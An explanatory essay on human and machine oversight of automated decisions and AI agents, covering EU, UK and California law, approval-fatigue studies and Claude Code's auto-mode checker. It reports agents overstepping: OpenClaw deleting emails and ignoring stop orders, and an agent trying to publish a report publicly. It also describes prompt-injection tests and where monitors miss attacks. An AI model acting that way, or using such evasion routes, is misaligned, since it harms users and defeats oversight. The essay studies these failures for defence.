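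The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, later restored part of the idea. Its preamble states, in a passage on when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract, that a person's ability to take the decision would not prevent a company from automating it. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the same passage now restates the individual's right not to be subject to automated processing, except under specific conditions.

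The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two institutions adopt a common text, Article 22 applies as originally worded.

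If the exception for contracts were wider, it would matter less whether a click counts as human involvement. A lender could openly automate its refusals, with no clerk approving them, and provide a person only when an applicant asked for one. A human override after the decision would replace human approval before it, and would help only applicants who know to ask.

### Tests in Britain and California

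The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with new articles, in force since February 2026. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on which kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

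Failing the test also has milder consequences than before. The general prohibition now covers only decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health data, and these decisions remain subject to strict conditions. A company may fully automate other significant decisions if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

California gives the most detailed definition of the three. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs, healthcare and similar matters. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if she knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision, reviews and analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis. Without such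 a reviewer, the business must give notice before it uses the system, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part.

| Rule | What the person has to do | If she does too little | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not defined, but a score can be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it | The company needs one of three exceptions | In force, with changes under negotiation |
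| UK Act of 2025 | Be meaningfully involved, taking account of profiling | The company must provide safeguards, with stricter conditions for sensitive data | In force |
| California's rules | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | The business must give notice, explanations and usually an opt-out | In effect, with compliance due from 1 January 2027 |

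If the four clerks were reviewing loan applications instead of invoices, Anna would fail California's definition because she could not change the decision, and Ben because he had no other information to analyse. Carla might well pass, because she looked at the relevant facts and had the authority to change the decision, and the definition doesn't limit how many cases a reviewer may handle in a shift. David would pass too, because the definition doesn't cover a reviewer's motives. Even so, the definition is a considerable improvement on "meaningful", because a company can use it to find out that its approval screen is missing something.

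### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses this through system design. Its human oversight rule applies to "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. An agent that sorts job applications would normally count as high-risk, but one that only pays suppliers' invoices does not.

The current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The developer must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it are able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

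- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Understanding and interpreting the system fall under epistemic access, while overriding and stopping it fall under causal power. The provision on automation bias touches on self-control, but no provision covers fitting intentions.

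Laws rarely name automation bias, but knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. A recruiter could complete a training course on it and still accept the agent's ranking, just as the pilots who received the false engine alert did what they had been sure they would not do.

The stop button also needs more thought for agents than for moving machines. If a clerk halts the accounts agent after it has changed the supplier's bank details but before it pays, the money is safe for the moment. But the false account number is still in the record, and the next payment could go to it. A safe state would require undoing the change as well.

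Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a system could comply by having someone monitor it who can intervene. Its decisions about job applicants could still count as solely automated under the GDPR, so companies need to check their compliance with each law separately.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on an identification by such a system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This combines verification with approval, since each person must check whether the match is right and either can prevent action by withholding confirmation.

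The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is large because police forces and border agencies are among the most obvious users of such systems, and a wrong match can lead to an arrest. Where it applies, Article 14 does not require even one person to verify a match separately before someone acts on it. The rest of the article still covers these systems.

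None of this binds companies yet. Amendments that took effect in July moved the start of the obligations for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety legislation, the obligations start on 2 August 2028. Hiring and credit systems on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore use an unmodified hiring system for years without meeting Article 14, though the GDPR already applies to it.

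### Testing by outcome or by procedure

Once the duties apply, someone has to establish whether an overseer is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor can work through a checklist of items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained on automation bias. Alternatively, researchers can run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time, and count how often they notice errors, intervene when necessary and correct bad outputs.

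The checklist costs little to follow, and a small company can know in advance what it has to do. An auditor can also use it before the system has harmed anyone. But Carla's employer could satisfy every item on it. Langer and colleagues add that a list could grow without end, since one could specify the overseer's skills, her hours and much else. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and companies could justify after the fact whatever they had built.

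An experiment measures whether the oversight works. If the accounts clerk turns out to approve 95% of sound payments and 95% of fraudulent ones, her approval is no evidence that a payment is sound, however carefully she appears to work.

A clerk would have to catch 29 frauds in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that she misses fewer than one in ten. At 500 invoices a day and one fraud in a thousand, 29 real frauds would take 58 working days to arrive, and the company might learn of the ones she missed only when suppliers complained. The company could plant false invoices instead, but a clerk who meets a planted fraud every hour may check more carefully than one who meets a real fraud every other day, so the test could overstate how many real frauds she catches.

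Langer and colleagues raise further objections to relying on experiments. Experiments require people trained in psychology or user research, the results may not transfer from one workplace to another, and it is unclear whether a company should repeat them after every software update or change of staff. Some errors also have no agreed definition. The accounts department can establish whether a payment was fraudulent, but fair hiring has several definitions, and a system cannot satisfy them all at once.

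Procedure also matters in ways that outcome tests don't measure. A rejected applicant has a right concerning her own case, and she could not learn whether anyone had read her application from a study showing that recruiters catch 90% of wrongful rejections. A log could show that someone opened her application, looked at more than the agent's ranking and had the authority to change the result. The log would not prove that the person thought about the application, and once recruiters know that the company counts opened files, some will open files without reading them.

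Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, with an experiment where a checklist leaves doubt. How much a company should rely on each depends on what it can find out afterwards. An accounts department can plant false invoices and count the misses, so it has little excuse for using a checklist alone. In hiring, nobody can say for certain which rejected applicants would have done the job well, so the company has to rely more on records of what the recruiter read and whether she could change the result.

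## Letting a model approve in place of a person

When a person approves safe and harmful requests alike, an organization can try to make that person more attentive or give the approval to a model instead. Software companies have moved far toward the second option. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, a second model answers those requests, and auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026. Anthropic tested the change by planting dangerous commands among the prompts.

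### How auto mode handles a request

Each action the agent proposes goes through a sequence that Anthropic set out in March 2026:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that can do little damage. The agent may read and search files without asking, and may edit files in the project's own folder, where a programmer can see the edits and undo them. Users can add permissions of their own.
2. A fast filter looks at everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system), web requests and actions in outside services. The filter is a model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
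3. If the filter blocks the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it answers. An action that passes this slower judgment also runs.
4. If the second answer is to block as well, the harness returns the refusal to the agent with the reason. It tells the agent to look for a safer method and not to work around the block.
5. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user. If the agent is running as a background job with nobody to ask, the harness ends the run.

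Auto mode suspends some permission rules that users wrote earlier, because those rules would let the riskiest commands skip the checker. For example, a rule that allows any Python program lets the agent do almost anything, including deleting files. The suspended rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

Returning refusals to the agent limits the disruption from false alarms, since a mistaken block usually leads to just one more attempt and the user may never hear of it. Sometimes, though, the user needs to know. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The checker blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

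Suppose the accounts agent worked under the same arrangement. The fixed rules would let it read the email with the new bank details, but a change to the supplier's record would go to the filter. The checker is instructed to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so it should refuse a change that nobody requested. This is only a guess, because Anthropic built and tuned the checker for programming.

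When one agent delegates part of its task to another, the checker watching the second agent receives the first agent's order in place of a user's, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the order when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions again when the result comes back.

### Why the checker does not read the agent's explanations

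The approving model does not see the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to approve. For example, an agent about to delete files may write that the user implicitly agreed earlier, or that the files are certainly its own. Aghion and Tirole would call these statements soft information and the command itself hard information.

Anthropic also tested a version of the checker that could read the agent's messages and the results of its actions, and it did worse on a set of real cases in which agents had overstepped. Another version, which read only the proposed actions, had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for because it did not have access to their requests.

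With this design, the checker can catch a harmful action even if the agent concealed its reasons, but it will let a plan through if each action looks innocent and only the agent's reasoning reveals the plan. Anthropic therefore treats monitoring of the reasoning as a separate and complementary defence.

By August Anthropic had given the checker more information, taken from sources other than the agent's prose. Before the agent uploads code, the software looks up whether the destination is public or private, since the same upload can be routine to a private destination and a leak to a public one. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the software looks up what work is there. An accounts checker could similarly use the supplier database, which holds the old account number and the date it was changed. Those records would be more useful to the checker than the agent's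 assurance that the supplier had confirmed the change.

### The error rates of March 2026

In the March tests, auto mode missed about nine of 52 cases, or 17%, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate of 0.4% is much more certain because it is based on 10,000 ordinary actions.

The two stages form what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, because an action runs if either stage approves it. Adding the slower stage could therefore only reduce false alarms and increase misses. Based on the published rates, the slower stage released about 95% of the sound actions that the filter had blocked and about 11% of the harmful ones. Anthropic accepted the additional misses because a checker that blocks 8.5% of ordinary work would drive users back to approving actions by hand or to approving everything.

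In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history, and someone who approved a similar action an hour ago has not approved this one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the checker's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. "Settle this invoice" could lead to the same mistake, because it sounds like consent to whatever the agent finds necessary to settle it.

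In March Anthropic recommended auto mode to people who had already switched off their approval prompts. It conceded that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approved every action. By August it claimed more for auto mode, based on several new tests.

One was a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the checker against the attacks that had succeeded, and Apollo then tried new attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The checker caught about half of the new attacks it would previously have missed, but missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

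In another test, Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, hid malicious instructions in material the agents had to read. None of its 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. This is weak evidence that the checker helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without any checker. An approving model had a clearer effect in Codex, OpenAI's rival product, where automatic review reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

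### The test with 1,053 people

To compare the model with people, which none of those tests does, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

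The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

The fall from 17% to 5% is what approval fatigue would produce, but it isn't quite proof. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. Even 17% is very low, and fatigue can hardly explain failures near the beginning of a session, so most testers were probably not reading the prompts at all.

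Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked 6 that auto mode had allowed.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a company kept the model and also required a person to approve everything the model passed, the person would see the 116 commands the model missed and stop 6 of them, or about 5%. Together they would catch 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the model alone. If the person's mistakes were unrelated to the model's, she would stop about 16 of the 116. She stops fewer, presumably because some commands look harmless to both.

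Catches like those 6 would take a lot of time in ordinary use. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, a person with this record would answer about 175,000 prompts for each dangerous command she stopped that the model had missed, which would take about 240 hours at five seconds a prompt.

The calculation holds only for reviewers as inattentive as these. A person who caught half of the 116 would raise the combined figure above 94%, which could well be worthwhile where a single miss is ruinous. The study didn't include careful reviewers, so we don't know how many of the 116 they would have caught.

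Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this study, so part of the 89% could come from blocking too readily. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March may no longer apply, because Anthropic changed the checker between March and August. Refusals at Gusto, a customer, aren't much help either. Anthropic cites the roughly 10% of sessions there that included a refusal as evidence that the checker is useful, but at the March rate, an entirely harmless session would have about a 10% chance of a false alarm by its 26th action.

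The testers also had little reason to worry, since the project was not theirs and they could guess that nothing valuable was at risk. A programmer whose own files are at stake may check more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it earns more when agents run longer. It published the raw counts, which is more than many vendors do, but it chose what counted as clearly dangerous. It may have had in mind the same categories it had written into the checker's rules.

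### What users do with real prompts

Data from actual use support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Anthropic found that users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People evidently do push back when they can read a proposal and form an opinion about it. But part of the gap must come from what they were reviewing, since most commands are routine, while people may dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety.

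A quarter of interactive sessions also started with all permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point either worked that way or turned off Claude Code's prompts for shell commands. For users who no longer receive prompts, auto mode adds a check and doesn't replace a human one.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant damage on the scale of deleting data from a live database. However, users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do riskier work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions.

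Programmers describe themselves as more careful than these figures suggest. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests and let them choose more than one description of their habits. Among them, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

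More than three quarters also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If Anthropic's testers were like these survey respondents, that extra care was not very effective, because 86% of the testers approved a plainly dangerous command. But the two groups are different people, and practitioners who answer a survey about permissions may be unusually interested in the subject.

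### When the model asks and the person decides

A company could avoid giving the model the final word by letting it settle the easy cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Ting Yan tested this arrangement in August 2026, in the experiment on permission rules reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

The 113 participants worked outside the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant handled email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's request and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had escalated to them. The third wrote standing rules in advance.

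| Who decided | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, on every action (34 people) | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| A model first, then the person (44 people) | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| The person's own standing rules (35 people) | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The groups are so small that the six-point difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. The standing rules' shortfall against approval of every action is more reliable, and Yan found a similar shortfall when counting only the participants who had joined before recruitment switched to filling that group.

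The model in the second group escalated all seven overreaching actions and raised false alarms on three of the eleven necessary ones. The participants then approved 142 of the 308 overreaching requests it had escalated to them, or 46%. Seeing fewer prompts did not make them stricter, since the people who had to answer all 18 prompts approved 40% of the same actions.

Yan's model referred doubtful actions to people, whose answers removed nearly half the protection it offered. Claude Code's auto mode instead refuses a doubtful action first and brings in the user only if the agent is stuck or chooses to ask. Had Yan's model worked that way, none of the seven actions would have run without a further request. For three of the eleven actions it needed, the assistant would have had to find another route or ask.

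Seven actions are too few to establish how good the model is. A model that missed a third of such actions would still catch all seven about once in 17 attempts. Yan also prepared the model's decisions before the experiment, one per action, so the experiment tested a single set of answers with 44 people.

"Overreach" means that the action went beyond the task, which some users might welcome. In the second group, 84% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which is hard to call a failure of oversight. Excluding the call, the approval rate falls from 46% to 40%. It is more worrying that 43% approved letting the assistant read private messages. But the exercise did not involve anyone's real messages or money, and participants finished it in about 11 minutes on average.

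Participants reported a high degree of control under all three designs, even the one that blocked the least. So a company that asks its approvers whether they feel in control will learn little about whether they stop anything.

### Why some people catch more than others

Yan's participants blocked 60% of the overreaching actions when they saw every request, while Anthropic's testers refused 14% of the dangerous commands. This doesn't necessarily mean that Yan's participants, who were lay people, were better judges. They read plain descriptions of what would happen, with details such as the amount and the recipient, and had no other work to do. More than a third of their prompts also contained something objectionable, which gave them a reason to keep looking.

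Approval depends heavily on what the approver can see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from a set of invoices. A note from a vendor contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so an approver that sees only the request cannot tell that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

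Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them harmful, on one of four screens. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. With the exact details of the action, they approved 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps reduced this to 32.5%. The fourth screen arranged the same facts around a sentence describing the action's expected result, and people approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, but the overall trend is clear.

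| Study | Approver and screen | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers, command text | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | Lay people, plain description | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers, consequence stated | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

These rows are not directly comparable because the bad requests differ in kind. They include a command that wipes a disk, an unwanted lounge pass, and a file that contains the wrong data. But the figures suggest that people catch far more bad requests when they can see what an action will do and expect some requests to be bad. An employer can make an action's effects easier to see, but it can't do much to make people expect bad requests, because real fraud is rare.

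Better screens also take more time. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the stated consequence, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the latter. At 33 seconds each, 3,000 actions a day would take more than 27 hours to review. Even with the best screen, people let through about a quarter of the harmful requests. In a separate test, on different cases from those the volunteers judged, Hossain and colleagues used the monitor behind the screen to block actions automatically, and the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

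### Fixed rules and reversible changes

If people are poor at answering prompts, a company might prefer fixed programs to a second model, since a fixed program cannot be persuaded. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents that destroyed or leaked files, or could have done so. In 52 of them, a filter had judged a command by its wording rather than its effect. For example, a rule against the standard delete command does not stop a Python program that deletes the same file. A list of forbidden words cannot judge effects, but auto mode's instructions tell the approving model to consider what a command would do, even when the command is inside a script.

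Failures of human review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent run without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt had included too little information, with some reports involving both. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but whoever approves it approves everything inside the file. The reports are useful for learning how approval fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because people who lose nothing seldom file reports.

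Zhong and colleagues propose removing most approvals. Their file system, YoloFS, holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, so the agent can work freely and the user reviews the net result once, at the end. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In 8, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the changes were still waiting for the user to reject them. YoloFS requires prior approval only for access to sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone.

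This seems better than either kind of approver wherever it is possible. An accounts department could partly copy it by holding the day's payments and releasing them together in the evening, after a person has reviewed every change of bank details. The payments are harder to take back once the bank has them.

### Judgments that nobody can mark as right or wrong

The approvals considered so far depend on questions with something close to a correct answer, such as whether a command destroys data the user wanted to keep. Many approvals in organisations are judgement calls, such as whether a project deserves a budget or whether a plan is any good, and the evidence for letting models make them is much weaker.

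*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final set contained 92 pairs of proposals in which researchers were confident that one was clearly better. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would agree with the favoured choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

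The margin of error is about ten points either way, and nearly all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. These included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both very strong at carrying out tasks. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to whether a proposal answers the question, which helps little when both proposals do. They think future models could close the gap with researchers.

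The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which research will succeed. They also disagreed a good deal among themselves, with estimated agreement of only 53% before the discussions and filtering. A model that did badly on the remaining pairs was therefore failing on the cases people found easiest to agree about. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. More time and a web search might well help both.

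A company that let a model approve such proposals would also have no quick way to find out that the model was approving the wrong ones, because the only way to judge its choices is to ask other people for their opinions.

### Which approvals to hand over

The case for letting a model approve requests is strong when the requests are frequent, involve ordinary software work, and come from users who would otherwise click "approve" or switch the prompts off. These users catch very little, while the model catches most of what is clearly dangerous. Adding a person's approval after the model's adds almost no protection. The model should be able to refuse requests by itself, because people approve nearly half of those it refers to them.

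The same evidence doesn't justify removing a careful reviewer from a decision with large consequences. Nobody has compared auto mode with such a reviewer, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An 11% miss rate may be tolerable for a programmer with backups, but not for a company that could lose its customer database. People should also keep approving budgets and research plans for now. In hiring and lending, replacing the approver could also remove human involvement that matters legally.

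Payments fall in between. A model can compare an account number with the one on file at any hour and refuse a mismatch, though a fixed program can do that too. The clerk is useful because she can ring the supplier and learn something that isn't in the company's files. It makes sense to send her the few changes of bank details instead of the 3,000 daily prompts, showing the old number, the new number and the source of each change. By default, she should hold the money until the supplier answers.

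A company that makes this change should test the model on the company's own payments, because results from programming may not carry over. Testing a model is easier than testing a clerk, because a model that judges each payment separately does not become more careful after a planted fraud. The company can therefore test it on hundreds of fake invoices in an afternoon, along with enough genuine ones to measure false alarms.

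## Who may stop whom

When a clerk and a model both check payments, either may block an invoice that the other would approve. The company has to decide beforehand whose decision stands, because the payment will either go out or be delayed while the disagreement is resolved.

### Final, delaying and overridable vetoes

A final veto cannot be overridden. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council holds one. A US president's veto is weaker, because Congress can override it with a two-thirds vote in each house. A delaying veto expires without being overridden. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, after which the House of Commons can pass them without its consent.

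For the 40,000 euro invoice, the company's payment software could refuse ever to pay the new account, hold the money for 24 hours, or hold it until the finance director releases it. The 24-hour delay helps only if somebody rings the supplier in that time. Otherwise, the thief still gets the money, a day later. A final veto would stop the thief, but a supplier who really had changed banks would never get paid.

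An agent's refusal is a veto only if it also stops people from doing the task themselves. The accounts agent has a veto over a payment if its refusal makes the bank's software reject the clerk's payment too. If the clerk can still log in to the bank and pay by hand, the agent has only declined to do the work.

### What a veto needs

For a veto to work, its holder needs notice of the action, time to respond, a mechanism that enforces the response, and a safe state in which to stop. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, had all of these except the enforcement mechanism.

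Yue had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, which quotes her posts, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long session to fit within the model's text limit. Yue says her instruction to wait was lost in the process.

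The agent then announced that it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list, as The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* recounts. Yue used her phone to order it repeatedly to stop, but it carried on. She had to run to the computer hosting the agent and kill its processes.

Accounts of the damage vary. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a conference speaker who said Yue lost her entire inbox, but the agent's message to her mentioned hundreds of emails, some of which it had only archived.

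The agent announced its plan, and Yue had enough time to type several objections. Stopping was also safe, since a half-sorted inbox harms nobody. But her objections went to the model that was deleting the emails, so they could work only if that model followed them. Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on the model following instructions.

An enforced block in the harness would have held any deletion the model requested until Yue approved it, whether or not the model still had her instruction. She could also have given the agent permission to read emails but not delete them. Verkkouutiset's *Metan johtaja liitti tekoälyagentin sähköpostiinsa* points out that OpenClaw does not require human approval for its actions.

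The weeks of success on the test inbox showed only that the model followed an instruction it could still read, since the inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction. An enforced block works the same way for an inbox of any size.

Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied that it did and had violated it. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just repeated the instruction. The agent also wrote a "hard rule" into its memory file, requiring explicit approval before bulk operations. Such a file may survive compaction better than a message, but the rule is still only text, which the model can fail to follow.

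The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, applies the demand for a mechanism to whole models. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a stop if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down. The company would carry out the order, because the government would have no switch of its own. This procedure might suit an incident that lasts for days, but it would be far too slow for one like Yue's.

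### Überlingen

Airlines have faced a harder problem, in which a machine and a person give opposite orders and neither order is to stop. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at the same height on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If a collision threatens, the two units coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend.

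The controller noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, although their copilot twice questioned the descent. Both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation.

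The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that the two airlines had trained their crews in opposite priorities. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The BFU found that the rules also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but did not make clear what a crew should do when the controller had ordered one.

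The Zurich controller could not correct the mistake because he did not know that TCAS had ordered the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew reported the descent 23 seconds after receiving the order, but other radio traffic drowned out the message. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on his screen but could not get through to Zurich by phone. The FAA notes that he could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the regulations required him to coordinate first with the Zurich controller, whom he could not reach.

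A near-collision in Japan in 2001 had followed the same pattern. In March 2003 the UN's aviation agency adopted clearer procedures, which applied from that November. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to follow a TCAS order immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They may not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Until then, the controller is not responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others that the manoeuvre affects. Once the conflict is over, the pilot promptly returns to the controller's instructions.

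TCAS has priority over the controller for less than a minute, in a situation that arises only when the controller's plan has already failed, and it has information about the other aircraft's next move that the controller lacks. The rule does not depend on TCAS being generally better than a controller at directing traffic. A rule that always favoured the controller would also have settled the argument in the Tupolev's cockpit, but this controller had worse information than TCAS, and the FAA concludes that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS.

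### A machine that takes the controls

Unlike TCAS, which relies on pilots to follow its instructions, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) flies the aircraft itself. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014, when flying into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Air Force Magazine reports that six earlier warning systems had not changed the accident rate. Unconscious pilots could not respond to warnings, and conscious pilots ignored or switched off warnings that came too early.

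Auto-GCAS continuously calculates how much time the aircraft has left to pull up, and it acts when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain. Pilots in tests did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so any pilot who intended to recover should already have done so. The system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed the system, credits it in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that one survivor was a trainee who had passed out under high acceleration.

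The pilot can still turn the system off. Early designs let the pilot override any part of a recovery, because pilots insisted on final authority. *Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes test flights in 1998 in which overriding the recovery for 0.3 seconds made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The engineers then stopped the pilot from rolling or turning during a recovery, but let the pilot pull up harder and kept a switch on the stick that disengages the system completely.

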